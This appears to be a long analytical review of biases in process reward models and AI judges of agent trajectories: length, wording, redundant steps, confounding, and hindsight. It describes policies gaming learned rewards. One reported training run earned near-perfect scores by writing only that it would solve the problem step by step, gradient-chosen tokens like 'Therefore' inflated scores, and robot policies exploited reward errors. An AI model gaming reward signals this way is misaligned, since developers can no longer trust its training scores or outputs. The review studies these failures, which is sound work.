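*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes the labeling method that takes the least work, which is to label every step by whether the final answer is correct. Every restatement and digression in a successful solution therefore gets a 1. Unlike GRPO, this method doesn't subtract the average reward for the task, so a step that appears mostly on easy tasks will have mostly positive labels.

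In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) try to learn from outcomes more selectively. They assume that a mathematics solution is correct only if every step is, so a failed solution must contain at least one bad step. Their PRM estimates the probability that each prefix contains an error, and training combines these estimates into a prediction for the whole solution. When they used the maximum estimate as that prediction, the PRM soon made meaningful predictions only at the last step, where it had the entire solution as input. They therefore use a weighted average that gives the most weight to the prefixes with the highest estimates but some weight to every prefix.

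The proof that outcomes alone can recover the right step labels assumes that, for harmless prefixes, the ratio of failed to successful solutions containing them stays below some limit. If a harmless opening sentence appeared only in failed solutions, outcomes alone could not distinguish it from an error. Even under this assumption, an inert step in a successful solution gets full marks because it contains no error.

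In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024) train a second model to predict the correct answer from each prefix and credit a step with the increase in the log-probability of that answer. An inert step gets zero. But their framework assumes that every correct step adds information about the answer, so it treats a step that adds none, such as a correct restatement, as a sign of failure.

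### How task difficulty makes a useless check look useful

Task difficulty can make a step that has no effect look helpful, even when every outcome label is accurate. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 trajectories, 600 on easy tasks and 400 on hard ones. The policy succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. It adds a final check, which never changes the outcome, to 80% of the easy trajectories and 20% of the hard ones, perhaps because it reaches its length limit on long problems.

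| Tasks | Final check | Trajectories | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 480 | 432 | 90% |
| Easy | No | 120 | 108 | 90% |
| Hard | Yes | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Hard | No | 320 | 96 | 30% |
| All | Yes | 560 | 456 | 81% |
| All | No | 440 | 204 | 46% |

Within each group of tasks, the check makes no difference to the success rate. Across all tasks, trajectories with the check succeed 35 percentage points more often, because 86% of them are on easy tasks, compared with 27% of those without it. Difficulty is the confounder because it affects both whether the policy checks and whether it succeeds.

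Copied outcome labels would give the checks an average of 0.81. Soft Monte Carlo labels would give the same average, because the prefixes before those checks already had an average success rate of 81%. The value would not change across each check, so only labels based on its level would wrongly credit the checks.

A PRM also receives the problem as input, and if it could classify difficulty perfectly, the check would add nothing to its prediction. With imperfect classification, the check still helps predict success. Suppose the PRM classifies 80% of tasks correctly in each group. Among tasks it classifies as easy, success is 88% with the check and 66% without. Among those it classifies as hard, success is 66% with the check and 35% without. Because the check carries information about difficulty that the PRM otherwise lacks, the best available prediction gives the check a higher score.

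### Why most step labels are positive

Failed solutions usually contain many good steps. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step eight, an annotator who stops at the first error labels seven steps acceptable and one negative. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed their annotators convincing wrong solutions. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended correctly, yet 73.1% of the step labels were positive.

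Many of the remaining 26.9% of labels must be neutral rather than negative. In the main phase of labelling, which produced about 95% of the labels, each solution could contribute at most one negative, so only around a tenth of the 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions can be negative. If neutral counts as positive, acceptable steps outnumber bad ones by roughly nine to one.

The usual training objective, cross-entropy, turns this imbalance into high scores for doubtful steps. For a step with label $y$ and score $r$, the loss is

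$$-\big[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\big]$$

Suppose a PRM can't tell 100 steps apart, and 90 of them have positive labels. The loss is lowest when all 100 get a score of 0.9, including the ten bad ones. This score is accurate for the group, but it means that a bad step gets a high score whenever the PRM can't distinguish it from steps that are mostly good.

A derivation can go wrong in many ways, while an inert step such as a restatement offers little opportunity for error. If 99% of restatements and 85% of derivations have positive labels, a PRM that can't check the mathematics will score restatements higher.

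### An attempt to reduce over-crediting

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, blame label imbalance and cross-entropy training for what they call overcredit bias. They measure the share of incorrect steps that a scorer accepts (its false-positive rate) on PRMBench, a collection of labelled reasoning steps. The rate was 69% for the 7-billion-parameter PRM from *The Lessons*, 79% for ReasonEval-7B, 49% for ThinkPRM-7B and 42% for GPT-4o. They say that existing models consistently accept too much, but GenPRM-7B accepted only 26% of incorrect steps and rejected 48% of correct ones.

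These figures cover wrong steps that a scorer accepts as right. They don't measure spurious credit directly, because a correct step that contributes nothing to the solution counts as a true positive. They do show how often looking acceptable is enough for a step to get credit.

Agrawal and colleagues propose a remedy called PRISM, unrelated to the method of the same name that combines step labels with a verdict on the answer. It trains the PRM on pairs of a good and a bad next step for the same prefix. The loss is $-\log \sigma(r^{+} - r^{-})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$ are the scores of the good and bad steps. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the share of positive labels in the dataset no longer matters. Because both steps follow the same prefix, task difficulty can't explain why one is better.

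PRM800K supplied about 26,000 such pairs. Agrawal and colleagues raised the total to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as bad next steps. When solving a quadratic equation, for example, the final root is a bad next step if the solution hasn't yet reached it. But if the actual next step is inert, such as a restatement, the pair could teach the PRM to prefer it to a later step that advances the solution.

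Training starts with pairs that the PRM already separates clearly and moves on to closer ones. It discards pairs in which the bad step currently scores higher as too difficult to learn from, although these are the most severe cases of over-crediting.

| Training of the 7B PRM | Incorrect steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Cross-entropy, enlarged data | 67.0% | 6.0% |
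| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The enlarged data barely helped without the pairwise loss. PRISM cut false positives by about a third, but it rejected nearly three times as many correct steps. The reported precision implies that about 86% of the benchmark's steps are correct. Out of 1,000 steps, PRISM would therefore accept 31 fewer bad ones and reject 72 more good ones, so it makes more mistakes in total.

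Agrawal and colleagues consider this a good trade because false positives do more damage in best-of-N selection. Suppose a scorer gives each attempt a yes or a no, a share $p$ of attempts is correct, $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate and $\beta$ is the share of correct attempts that it rejects. As the number of attempts grows, the chance of selecting a correct one approaches

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}$$

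If $\alpha$ is zero, the ceiling is 1, and false negatives only increase the number of attempts needed. If $\alpha$ is positive, more attempts can't overcome the ceiling, and false negatives lower it, a case the paper's theorem leaves out. PRISM still raises the ceiling from 37% to 44%, assuming $p = 0.3$ and using the step error rates in place of rates on whole attempts.

PRISM's results in actual use are mixed. A small policy trained with GRPO on the PRM's scores reached 42.5% accuracy on GSM8K with PRISM, compared with 31.2% with the original PRM. On MATH-500, it reached 15.8% with PRISM and 14.2% with the original. Accuracy was slightly lower with PRISM on two other benchmarks. The comparison doesn't include the policy's accuracy before training, so it can't show whether either PRM helped. On ProcessBench, where a scorer has to find the first error in a solution, PRISM's combined score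 was about the same as the original PRM's.

PRMBench also has a category for redundant steps, which are the closest it has to inert ones. The original PRM had its lowest score in this category, 49.1, and PRISM raised it only to 53.5. Getting better at detecting wrong steps evidently does little to help a PRM detect unnecessary ones.

### From ranking attempts to training a policy

A scorer that only ranks finished attempts can rank them well without identifying what caused success. Suppose that on one task the policy finds a good approach in half of its attempts. With a good approach, it succeeds 90% of the time and adds a final check 80% of the time. Otherwise, it succeeds 30% of the time and adds the check 20% of the time. Even if the check has no effect on success, attempts that include it succeed 78% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, so choosing an attempt with the check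 is a good decision.

*The Lessons*, which compares PRMs trained on different labels, gives some support to this defence. In best-of-8 selection on mathematics, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels chose a correct answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. The Monte Carlo PRM was much worse at finding errors on ProcessBench, with an average score of 40.1 compared with 56.5. A scorer can thus rank answers comparatively well while judging individual steps poorly. But the advantage in ranking is small, and choosing the most common answer did better than either PRM, at 66.2%.

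The defence weakens once the scores serve as rewards, because the policy can then add the check to any attempt. If it adds the check to every attempt, the check is no longer evidence about the approach. The success rate is still 60%, but a scorer that learned from the old attempts still predicts 78%.

Even a small bias can have a large effect on the policy. Agrawal and colleagues use a standard result for training that penalizes departures from a starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy under that objective chooses step $y$ with probability

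$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the score and $\beta$ now stands for the strength of the penalty. Take two equally useful steps, one of which scores 0.3 higher because of its wording. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of choosing it over the other by $e^3$, or about 20.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) had already documented this problem in robotics. The researchers trained reward models to predict which of two simulated robot trajectories was better, then trained policies on the learned rewards.

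| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success of the policy trained on the learned reward | Success of the policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored these poor policies above the good ones, so the policies had learned what the rewards favoured. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, where a learned reward predicts well on test data but leads to bad behaviour when a policy optimizes it. In the reaching task, good trajectories had slightly faster joint movements on average, and the policy learned to fold the robot's arm and spin it. The training data contained too few examples of spinning arms to show that spinning was worthless.

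Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed greatly improved the reaching policy, but it didn't help with feeding. There the reward model's error involved a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. The spoon nearly always approached from the front, so the reward kept rising as the spoon moved backwards, and the policy carried it past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Developers also can't simply remove the misleading input from a PRM, because an inert check uses the same words as a useful one.

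Tien and colleagues trained their reward models with the same kind of pairwise loss as PRISM, so comparing examples in pairs doesn't by itself stop a scorer from relying on correlates. PRISM's shared prefixes rule out task difficulty as the explanation for a preference, but a habit of wording that is more common in good next steps than in bad ones could still explain it.

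## Which surface features do process reward models reward?

Researchers have tested whether PRM scores depend on length, wording, extra steps, agreement with the question and the style of reasoning models. Nearly all of these tests use mathematics problems, and none involves an agent that uses tools. Two PRMs appear in several of the tests. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from *The Lessons*, scores steps for correctness, while Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates how likely the attempt is to succeed.

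### Length

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *CoLD* that PRMs give longer steps higher scores. They lengthened steps from an existing dataset, either by duplicating text or by having the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in more words without changing the meaning. The same PRM scored both versions, and the longer ones consistently scored higher. The main text plots score against length but gives neither a correlation coefficient nor an average change, so the size of the effect is unclear. It also doesn't name the PRM.

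Their correction has three parts. The first is a penalty proportional to length. The second is a bias estimator, an extra model that learns to detect wordiness and receives its input with random noise added, so that it relies less on what the step means. The third is joint training of the estimator and the PRM. If $r$ is the PRM's score, $b$ the estimator's output, $\ell$ the length in tokens and $\sigma$ the logistic function, the corrected score is

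$$r^* = r\,\sigma(b) - c\,\sigma(b) - \alpha\ell$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the correction. Joint training pushes the correlation between the PRM's score and length toward zero, and the correlation between the estimator's output and length away from zero.

The first two terms combine to $(r-c)\,\sigma(b)$, so a higher $b$ lowers the corrected score only if $r$ is below $c$. Suppose a step has $r=0.9$, and $\sigma(b)$ is 0.5 for a concise version and 0.8 for a wordy one. With $c=1$, the two terms sum to −0.05 for the concise version and −0.08 for the wordy one, as intended. With $c=0.5$, they sum to 0.20 and 0.32, which favours the wordy version. The training loss also does not favour a positive correlation between $b$ and length over a negative one. The penalty $\alpha\ell$ is therefore the only term certain to penalise length.

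Zheng and colleagues tested the correction in best-of-16 selection. Llama-3-70B-Instruct generated 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt's score was that of its lowest-scoring step. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, and GSM-Plus is a variant of GSM8K.

| Correction | MATH500 accuracy | Average length | GSM-Plus accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | 556 | 71.0% | 325 |
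| Penalty only | 44.8% | 495 | 71.5% | 300 |
| Penalty and estimator | 48.0% | 370 | 72.1% | 259 |
| Estimator and joint training | 48.2% | 495 | 73.2% | 237 |
| All three | 49.2% | 313 | 73.8% | 203 |

With two weaker policies, the full correction raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point. Zheng and colleagues warn that the penalty alone can reduce accuracy, but this warning is based on a MATH500 score of 43.2% in one of their tables. Another table lists 44.8% for the same setting, and the average printed beside the 43.2% is correct only if the score is 44.8%.

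The accuracy gain is better evidence that the PRM had a length bias than the shorter selections are, because subtracting length favours short attempts whatever the PRM does. If wrong attempts were just longer than right ones, a length penalty would help even an unbiased PRM, but here the penalty alone barely helped.

They also used the correction in training. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO reached higher accuracy on MATH500 and wrote shorter solutions with the corrected PRM than with the uncorrected one. Outside mathematics, the correction improved selection with VersaPRM in several subjects of a general knowledge benchmark, including economics and philosophy.

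### Wording

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found that wordiness had almost no effect. Their benchmark, PRM-BiasBench, pairs thousands of solutions from ProcessBench with edited versions. GPT-4o made eight kinds of edits. One that adds wordiness changes "Divide both sides by 4 to isolate x" to a sentence that begins "Now, in order to solve for the variable x". Another inserts a false assumption, such as that two numbers are both greater than 20.

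A solution's score is its lowest step score under the Qwen PRM and its last step score under the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. The table shows the mean change after each edit.

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
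| Change the question's numbers | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Skywork's scores fell slightly whether the edit added words or removed them. A preference for length would have raised the score in one case and lowered it in the other. If the two edits changed the length by about the same amount, length accounts for a change of only 0.005 in either direction, and the remaining 0.035 is a drop from rewriting the text at all.

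The results for false assumptions are more worrying. Changing the numbers lowered Skywork's mean score by 0.45. If every row covers the same solutions, the original mean was therefore at least 0.45, and inserting a false assumption lowered it by at most a third. The Qwen PRM's scores fell much more, but unevenly. Many dropped by a full point, while a substantial group hardly changed.

The paper contradicts itself on how scores change when a solution appears under a different question. According to the text, Skywork's score usually fell by about 0.8 and Qwen's hardly changed. In the appendix table, Skywork's mean score fell by 0.20 and Qwen's by 0.32. Given that mean and the table's standard deviation of 0.25 for Skywork, at most about 15% of Skywork's scores could have fallen by 0.8 or more. The two accounts can't both be right, so it's unclear which PRM is better at detecting that a solution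 belongs to another problem.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that PRMs detect fluency more than they verify reasoning. The style edits alone don't support this, because they replace one fluent text with another and show only that PRMs give both nearly the same score. Testing whether PRMs reward fluency would require clumsy versions of the same steps.

Searching for text that raises the score gives more direct evidence. Tiwari and colleagues used the PRM's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the score, to find 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions. These were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Appending them to eight other flawed solutions raised the mean score of the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM from 0.305 to 0.924. The same method raised the larger Skywork PRM's mean only from 0.320 to 0.377, and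 it lowered the Qwen PRM's from 0.287 to 0.245. So connecting words can greatly raise a small PRM's scores for flawed solutions, at least when an optimizer chooses their order.

### Why the two studies disagree about length

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. CoLD's joint training acts on the correlation between length and score across different steps, and its selection results come from choosing among different solutions. Suppose 95% of long steps and 80% of short steps are correct, and a PRM scores every correct step 1 and every incorrect step 0. Long steps then score 0.15 higher on average, although adding words to a step would not change its score. Forcing the correlation to zero in that case would take away credit that long steps deserve. Zheng and colleagues themselves note that very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning.

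But Zheng and colleagues' plot of lengthened steps also compares versions of the same step, as PRM-BiasBench does, so this explanation isn't enough. The edits differ in strength, since duplicating a passage is a cruder change than making a sentence wordier. Zheng and colleagues also plotted step scores, while Tiwari and colleagues reduced each solution to its lowest or last score, which can hide changes elsewhere. Finally, Tiwari and colleagues inspected pairs by hand if the score had changed by more than 0.5, and discarded those with confounding faults. This inspection could remove only pairs with large changes, which tilts the benchmark somewhat toward finding no effect.

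The PRMs also differ. Zheng and colleagues trained their main one on PRM800K and Math-Shepherd data, while Tiwari and colleagues tested two public ones. The Qwen PRM appears in both studies. When Zheng and colleagues added the penalty and a separately trained estimator to it, its best-of-16 accuracy on MATH500 rose from 45.0% to 49.0%, and the average length of the selected solutions fell from 595 tokens to 331. An uncorrected Math-Shepherd PRM selected solutions averaging 459 tokens from the same policy. But the results don't include the average length of all 16 attempts, so we can't tell whether either PRM favoured long ones.

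The two findings on the Qwen PRM are compatible, because an effect too small to matter in an average can still affect selection. If several attempts score close to 1, a difference of 0.01 can decide which one is selected. For this PRM and the larger Skywork PRM, the paired edits are the better evidence on whether extra words in a step raise its score, and they suggest that the effect is very small. Zheng and colleagues' own PRM may well have a length bias, but they haven't shown that PRMs in general do.

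### Extra steps, confident wording and restated goals

A solution can also become longer by gaining steps. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) inserted redundant steps that restate or verify something already in the solution. In a separate test, they added confident phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition". They used 4,687 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct and had deliberately introduced an error into about half of them. Human reviewers checked a sample of 500 edited solutions and confirmed that the two edits almost never changed the final answer.

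The table shows the correlation between score and correctness before any edit, how much it fell after the extra steps were added, and how many solutions' scores rose by more than 10%.

| PRM | Original correlation | Loss after extra steps | Gained over 10%: extra steps | Gained over 10%: confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 47.6% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 38.8% | 8.1% |
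| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 22.4% | 6.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Confident phrases reduced the correlation between PRM scores and correctness by only 0.02 at most, and they lowered Math-Shepherd's mean score by only 0.003. Extra steps had a much larger effect in four of the five PRMs. The exception was RLHFlow, whose scores were hardly correlated with correctness to begin with, so there was little correlation to reduce.

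These results depend on averaging the step scores. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, and someone inserts $m$ steps with an average of $\bar r_{\text{ins}}$, the average changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{ins}} - \bar r)$$

which ignores any effect of the new steps on the scores of later ones. Two restatements that score 0.90 raise an eight-step solution with an average of 0.40 to 0.50, but leave one with an average of 0.90 where it was. Padding thus helps bad solutions most. If every solution moved toward 0.90 by the same proportion, though, the correlation with correctness would stay the same. The loss in the table must come from differences between solutions in how the PRM scores the added steps, or in how large a share of the solution they make up.

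The share of solutions that gained more than 10% overstates the problem somewhat, because it counts only increases and measures them relative to the original score. A rise from 0.050 to 0.056 counts as much as one from 0.80 to 0.89. For Math-Shepherd, 22.4% of the solutions gained more than 10%, but the mean score fell by 0.027 because the added steps scored slightly below the original ones. When Shihab and colleagues added neutral filler text instead, the correlation for this PRM fell by only 0.012, compared with 0.128 for the redundant steps, so adding text of any kind doesn't fully explain the drop.

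Adding words within a step barely changed the Qwen PRM's scores, but adding steps raised the average step score of nearly half the solutions. That increase depends on averaging, because padding alone can't raise the minimum step score, which Tiwari and colleagues used for this PRM.

None of these studies isolates how much credit a PRM gives to a restated goal in an otherwise normal solution. The extra steps come closest, but the results don't separate restatements from redundant checks. A restated goal also repeats the question rather than an earlier line of the solution. The nearest evidence on how the Qwen PRM scores such openings is a training run by Tiwari and colleagues, in which the policy earned almost perfect scores by writing only that it would solve the problem step by step.

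### Agreement between question and solution

A PRM should need the question to judge whether a solution answers it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* by removing or altering the question, and by cutting steps from the solution. They used two Skywork PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two reward models from the RLHFlow project, one of which scores only whole solutions. They used a PRM's score for the last step as its score for the whole solution.

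Removing the question changed the smaller Skywork PRM's scores least, swapping in another question changed them moderately, and replacing the question's numbers with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K. PRM-BiasBench also shows the biggest drop for changed numbers. Cutting the second half of a solution often changed its score more than cutting the first half, and leaving only the final answer changed it most.

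The next table shows how this affects best-of-N selection. It gives average accuracies on four mathematics benchmarks. The policy is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct in the first column and a one-billion-parameter Llama model in the second.

| What the PRM receives | Skywork 7B, best of 16 | RLHFlow PRM, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No PRM, single attempt | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 67.4% | 33.0% |
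| Solution without the question | 67.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of the steps removed | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| Second half of the steps removed | 64.5% | 29.7% |
| Solution with another question | 64.7% | 23.2% |

Skywork kept nearly all of its benefit without the question. The RLHFlow PRM lost 1.9 of its 8.2 points, which is more than the "minor" loss Xu and colleagues describe. They conclude that reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent and fits the question, but don't understand how the solution follows from the problem, which is what they mean by "causality". They didn't measure whether a step changed the chance of success.

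A good scorer would probably produce some of these results too. A mathematics solution usually repeats the relevant quantities and names what it is calculating, so much of the question can be recovered from the solution. All attempts at a problem also share the same question, and a scorer can often rank them by looking for errors in the working. When the question is swapped, a perfect verifier would reject every attempt because none of them answers the new question. Its selection would then be no better than chance, which is roughly what happened with both PRMs.

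Removing the second half of each solution is a more informative test of step scores. When Skywork scored only the first half, its selections were between 64.3% and 65.1% accurate across groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts, hardly better than a single attempt. Its midpoint score therefore contained almost no information about which attempt would succeed, although averaging over benchmarks on which this policy already does well could hide small real differences. A training run that rewards steps at the midpoint relies on that information.

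A scorer that looks for consistency will also tend to approve of restatements and repeated checks.

### The style of reasoning models

Some language models write out long reasoning before their final solution, often pausing to reconsider or check. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, tested how Qwen2.5-Math-PRM handles this style. They had three such reasoning models and four standard mathematics models solve problems from three benchmarks. At every step, the model wrote five candidates and the PRM selected one.

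This helped the standard models on every benchmark. Mathstral-7B, for instance, improved from 40% to 54.6% on MATH500. The reasoning models did worse in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, though often only slightly. Qwen3-8B fell from 74% to 72.8% on MATH500 and from 34% to 29.8% on MinervaMath. In the ninth combination, a reasoning model based on Llama rose from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that the PRM consistently fails to improve such models.

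To find out why, Dontsov and colleagues used a simple linear model to predict the PRM's score from its internal state at each of its 28 layers, with 12,000 steps from each policy. For standard solutions, the early layers predicted almost nothing, and predictions were best in the second half of the network. For reasoning models, the second layer already explained more than 60% of the variation in scores. Early layers have combined little information from different parts of a text, so superficial features evidently predict much of the variation in these scores. This doesn't prove that the PRM uses them. For example, if steps that open with "Wait" often follow a mistake, the word would predict the scores even if the PRM were responding to the mistake.

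They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features at layer 15 that were consistently more than about 2.3 times as active on text from reasoning models as on standard solutions. Of the 50 they found, 40 responded to formatting, such as spacing, punctuation and special characters, and 10 responded to mathematical content or the structure of mathematical prose.

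Dontsov and colleagues overstate this result when they call it direct evidence that the PRM relies on style instead of evaluating the mathematics. They selected the features for telling two kinds of text apart, and formatting is an obvious difference between those texts. They didn't switch the features off to see whether the scores changed. The 80% is a share of the distinguishing features, so it doesn't measure how much of the score depends on formatting. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, which includes work on code generation, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a related tendency for PRMs to prefer responses with similar underlying patterns. They measured this with gradients, which don't identify the surface features involved.

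Reasoning models typically include many routine checks in their solutions. When asked for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, Qwen3-8B soon reached the right answer, −50, and then tested its method on sums of two, four, six and ten terms. Dontsov and colleagues print this solution as an example but don't report whether the PRM scored the checks higher or lower than the steps that produced the answer.

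## What do model judges credit when they read an agent's trajectory?

A model judge scoring an early step often has the finished trajectory in its input, and sometimes the outcome too. He and colleagues argue that this extra information, which should help, also biases the judgment, and they tested this claim on coding agents.

### Showing the judge what came later

He and colleagues gave a model judge (GPT-5.5) 70 of their agents' attempts to find the files that a fix would need to change, and had it pick the step most to blame in each. They did this twice with the same rubric, once giving the judge the whole trajectory and the outcome, and once giving it only the first 60% of the trajectory and no outcome.

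When given the whole trajectory, the judge chose a later step in 59 attempts, the same step in 10 and an earlier step in one. The average position of the chosen step, as a fraction of the trajectory's length, rose from 0.214 to 0.751, which in a 20-step trajectory is from about step 4 to step 15.

He and colleagues repeated the comparison on 23 of these attempts with two more judges, one of them specialised for code. The average shift was 0.534 for GPT-5.5, 0.435 for Qwen3.6-plus and 0.394 for Qwen3-coder-plus. Chance could explain the differences between the judges, but 23 attempts are too few to show that the judges behave alike.

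### Why hindsight can mislead

Later steps partly result from the step the judge is scoring, so a comparison that holds them fixed leaves out some of that step's effect and can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

Suppose an agent works on 400 issues, half of them easy and half hard. It starts each issue with a thorough or a quick search, chosen at random. It can fix an issue only if it opens the right file, and once the file is open, the kind of search no longer affects whether it succeeds.

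| Search | Issues | Attempts | Right file opened | Issue fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Easy | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Thorough | Hard | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| Quick | Easy | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Quick | Hard | 100 | 10 | 5 |

The thorough search leads to a fix in 125 of 200 attempts and the quick one in 75 of 200, so the thorough search raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. But among attempts where the agent opened the right file, the success rate is 78% after a thorough search and 94% after a quick one. Quick searches seldom find the file on hard issues, so most of the attempts where they find it are on easy ones.

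Opening the file is a collider, the statistical term for something that two other factors both affect, here the search and the difficulty of the issue. A judge that could also identify the difficulty would avoid the reversal, but it would then find that the search had no effect. Once the right file is open, every attempt on an easy issue succeeds and half of those on hard issues do, whichever search was used. The search affects success only by getting the file opened, so a judge that takes the opened file as given will credit the later step instead. He and colleagues predicted a shift toward later steps for this reason.

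Whether hindsight counts as a bias depends on the question being asked. Someone debugging a failed attempt wants to know whether a different action would have rescued that attempt. He et al. define the probability of necessity to measure this, taking the failure as given. Training instead requires knowing whether a step makes success more likely from a given prefix, because the policy will have to select the step again without information about what follows.

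Later steps can also reveal what an earlier one was for. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), six judges scored 2,849 actions from 167 trajectories. They were first given only the prefix and the action, then also the environment's immediate response, and then growing shares of the remaining trajectory. The extra context changed how they ranked the actions. In one task, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. Given the whole trajectory, one judge recognised that heating the mug depended on the steps before it. Its scores had not reflected this when its context ended at the immediate response. That dependency was real, but a changed ranking isn't necessarily closer to the actions' causal effects.

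### How much of the shift is mechanical?

Part of the shift that He and colleagues found comes from how they built the two conditions, because a judge that sees only the first 60% of a trajectory can't choose a step beyond 0.60. The table compares the observed shift with what three simple rules that don't depend on the steps' content would produce.

| How the judge chooses | Average position, first 60% only | Average position, whole trajectory | Shift |
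|---|---|---|---|
| Any step at random | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Always 36% of the way through its input | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Always 75% of the way through its input | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Observed | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

The observed shift is well above all three, but a judge that considers the content could also shift without any hindsight. Suppose it scores each step from the prefix alone and then picks the worst. When it receives the whole trajectory instead of the first 60%, its choice either stays the same or moves later. It stays the same if the worst step is in the first 60%, and moves later if the worst step comes after that, because the judge didn't receive that step in the shorter condition.

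The choice moved later in 59 cases, stayed the same in 10 and moved earlier in one, which fits this pattern almost perfectly. He and colleagues report a very small p-value for these counts, but their test wrongly assumes that without hindsight the choice would move earlier as often as later. The average of 0.751 also implies that at least 27 of the 70 choices lay beyond the 60% mark, where the judge with the shorter input could not have matched them.

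The average positions suggest that hindsight played some part. On average, the judge chose a step about a third of the way through the shorter input, but three quarters of the way through the whole trajectory. A judge without hindsight would do this only if the worst steps were mostly near the end of the trajectory and the next worst near the beginning, with few in between, which is possible but seems unlikely.

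Even so, the experiment can't show how large the effect of hindsight is, or whether it comes from the later steps or from the outcome, since the judge gained both at once. The two additional judges don't settle this, because they were given the same 60% cut. He and colleagues had first cut each trajectory just before the step that their causal estimate selected, which would have produced a shift even without hindsight. They corrected this by fixing the cut at 60%, which made it independent of the estimate but still limited which steps the judge could choose.

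A cleaner test would have the judge choose from the first 60% of the steps in both conditions and vary only whether it also sees the remaining steps. A separate comparison could then show the judge the outcome as well. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* comes closer to this design because its judges scored every action in every condition.

### Steps that touch the right file

He and colleagues also examined which steps the judge selected when it had the whole trajectory. In 90% of attempts, it chose a step that operated on a target file or revealed one in the tool's output, though only 41% of all steps did so. Among these steps, it favoured late ones, with an average position of 0.746, compared with 0.5 for random choice.

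Simple rules reproduce some of this behaviour. The judge chose the last step that touched or revealed a target file in 24% of attempts, compared with about 5% expected for a random step. It chose the last step of the trajectory in 17%, and the first step that revealed a target file in only 4%. The judge evidently used more than these rules, but how late a step came and whether it involved the right file explain a good part of its choices.

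A step that involves the right file is relevant to the task but may not have changed the outcome. Each attempt contained 8.7 such steps on average. The agent needs to discover a file only once, so many of the others may be rereadings or further searches that return a name it already has. Some of these could still matter, for example if a second reading convinces the agent that the file belongs in its answer. We can't tell which ones mattered from the file's name appearing in a command or an output. Counting these steps also misses searches that find nothing, which can be decisive, as an earlier example showed.

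These results don't prove that the judge's choices were causally wrong, because the study's replay estimates were too noisy to measure reliably what each step contributed. The preference for target files also varied between judges. On the 23 shared attempts, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-coder-plus each chose steps involving target files 83% of the time, compared with 57% for Qwen3.6-plus. The baseline was 44%, so the Qwen3.6-plus result could be due to chance.

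The judges were assigning blame, whereas spurious credit concerns praise. The argument about colliders applies equally to both, but the size and direction of the observed shift may differ for praise. The first step that reveals a target file would be a natural choice for praise, but a judge looking for faults has little reason to pick it. However, only 19 of the 70 attempts failed. In the other 51, the judge had no failure to explain and may have been choosing something closer to the most important step. If it would praise the same steps, late actions on the right file would get more credit than the searches that led there. In the coding example from the first section, that would favour the second test run.

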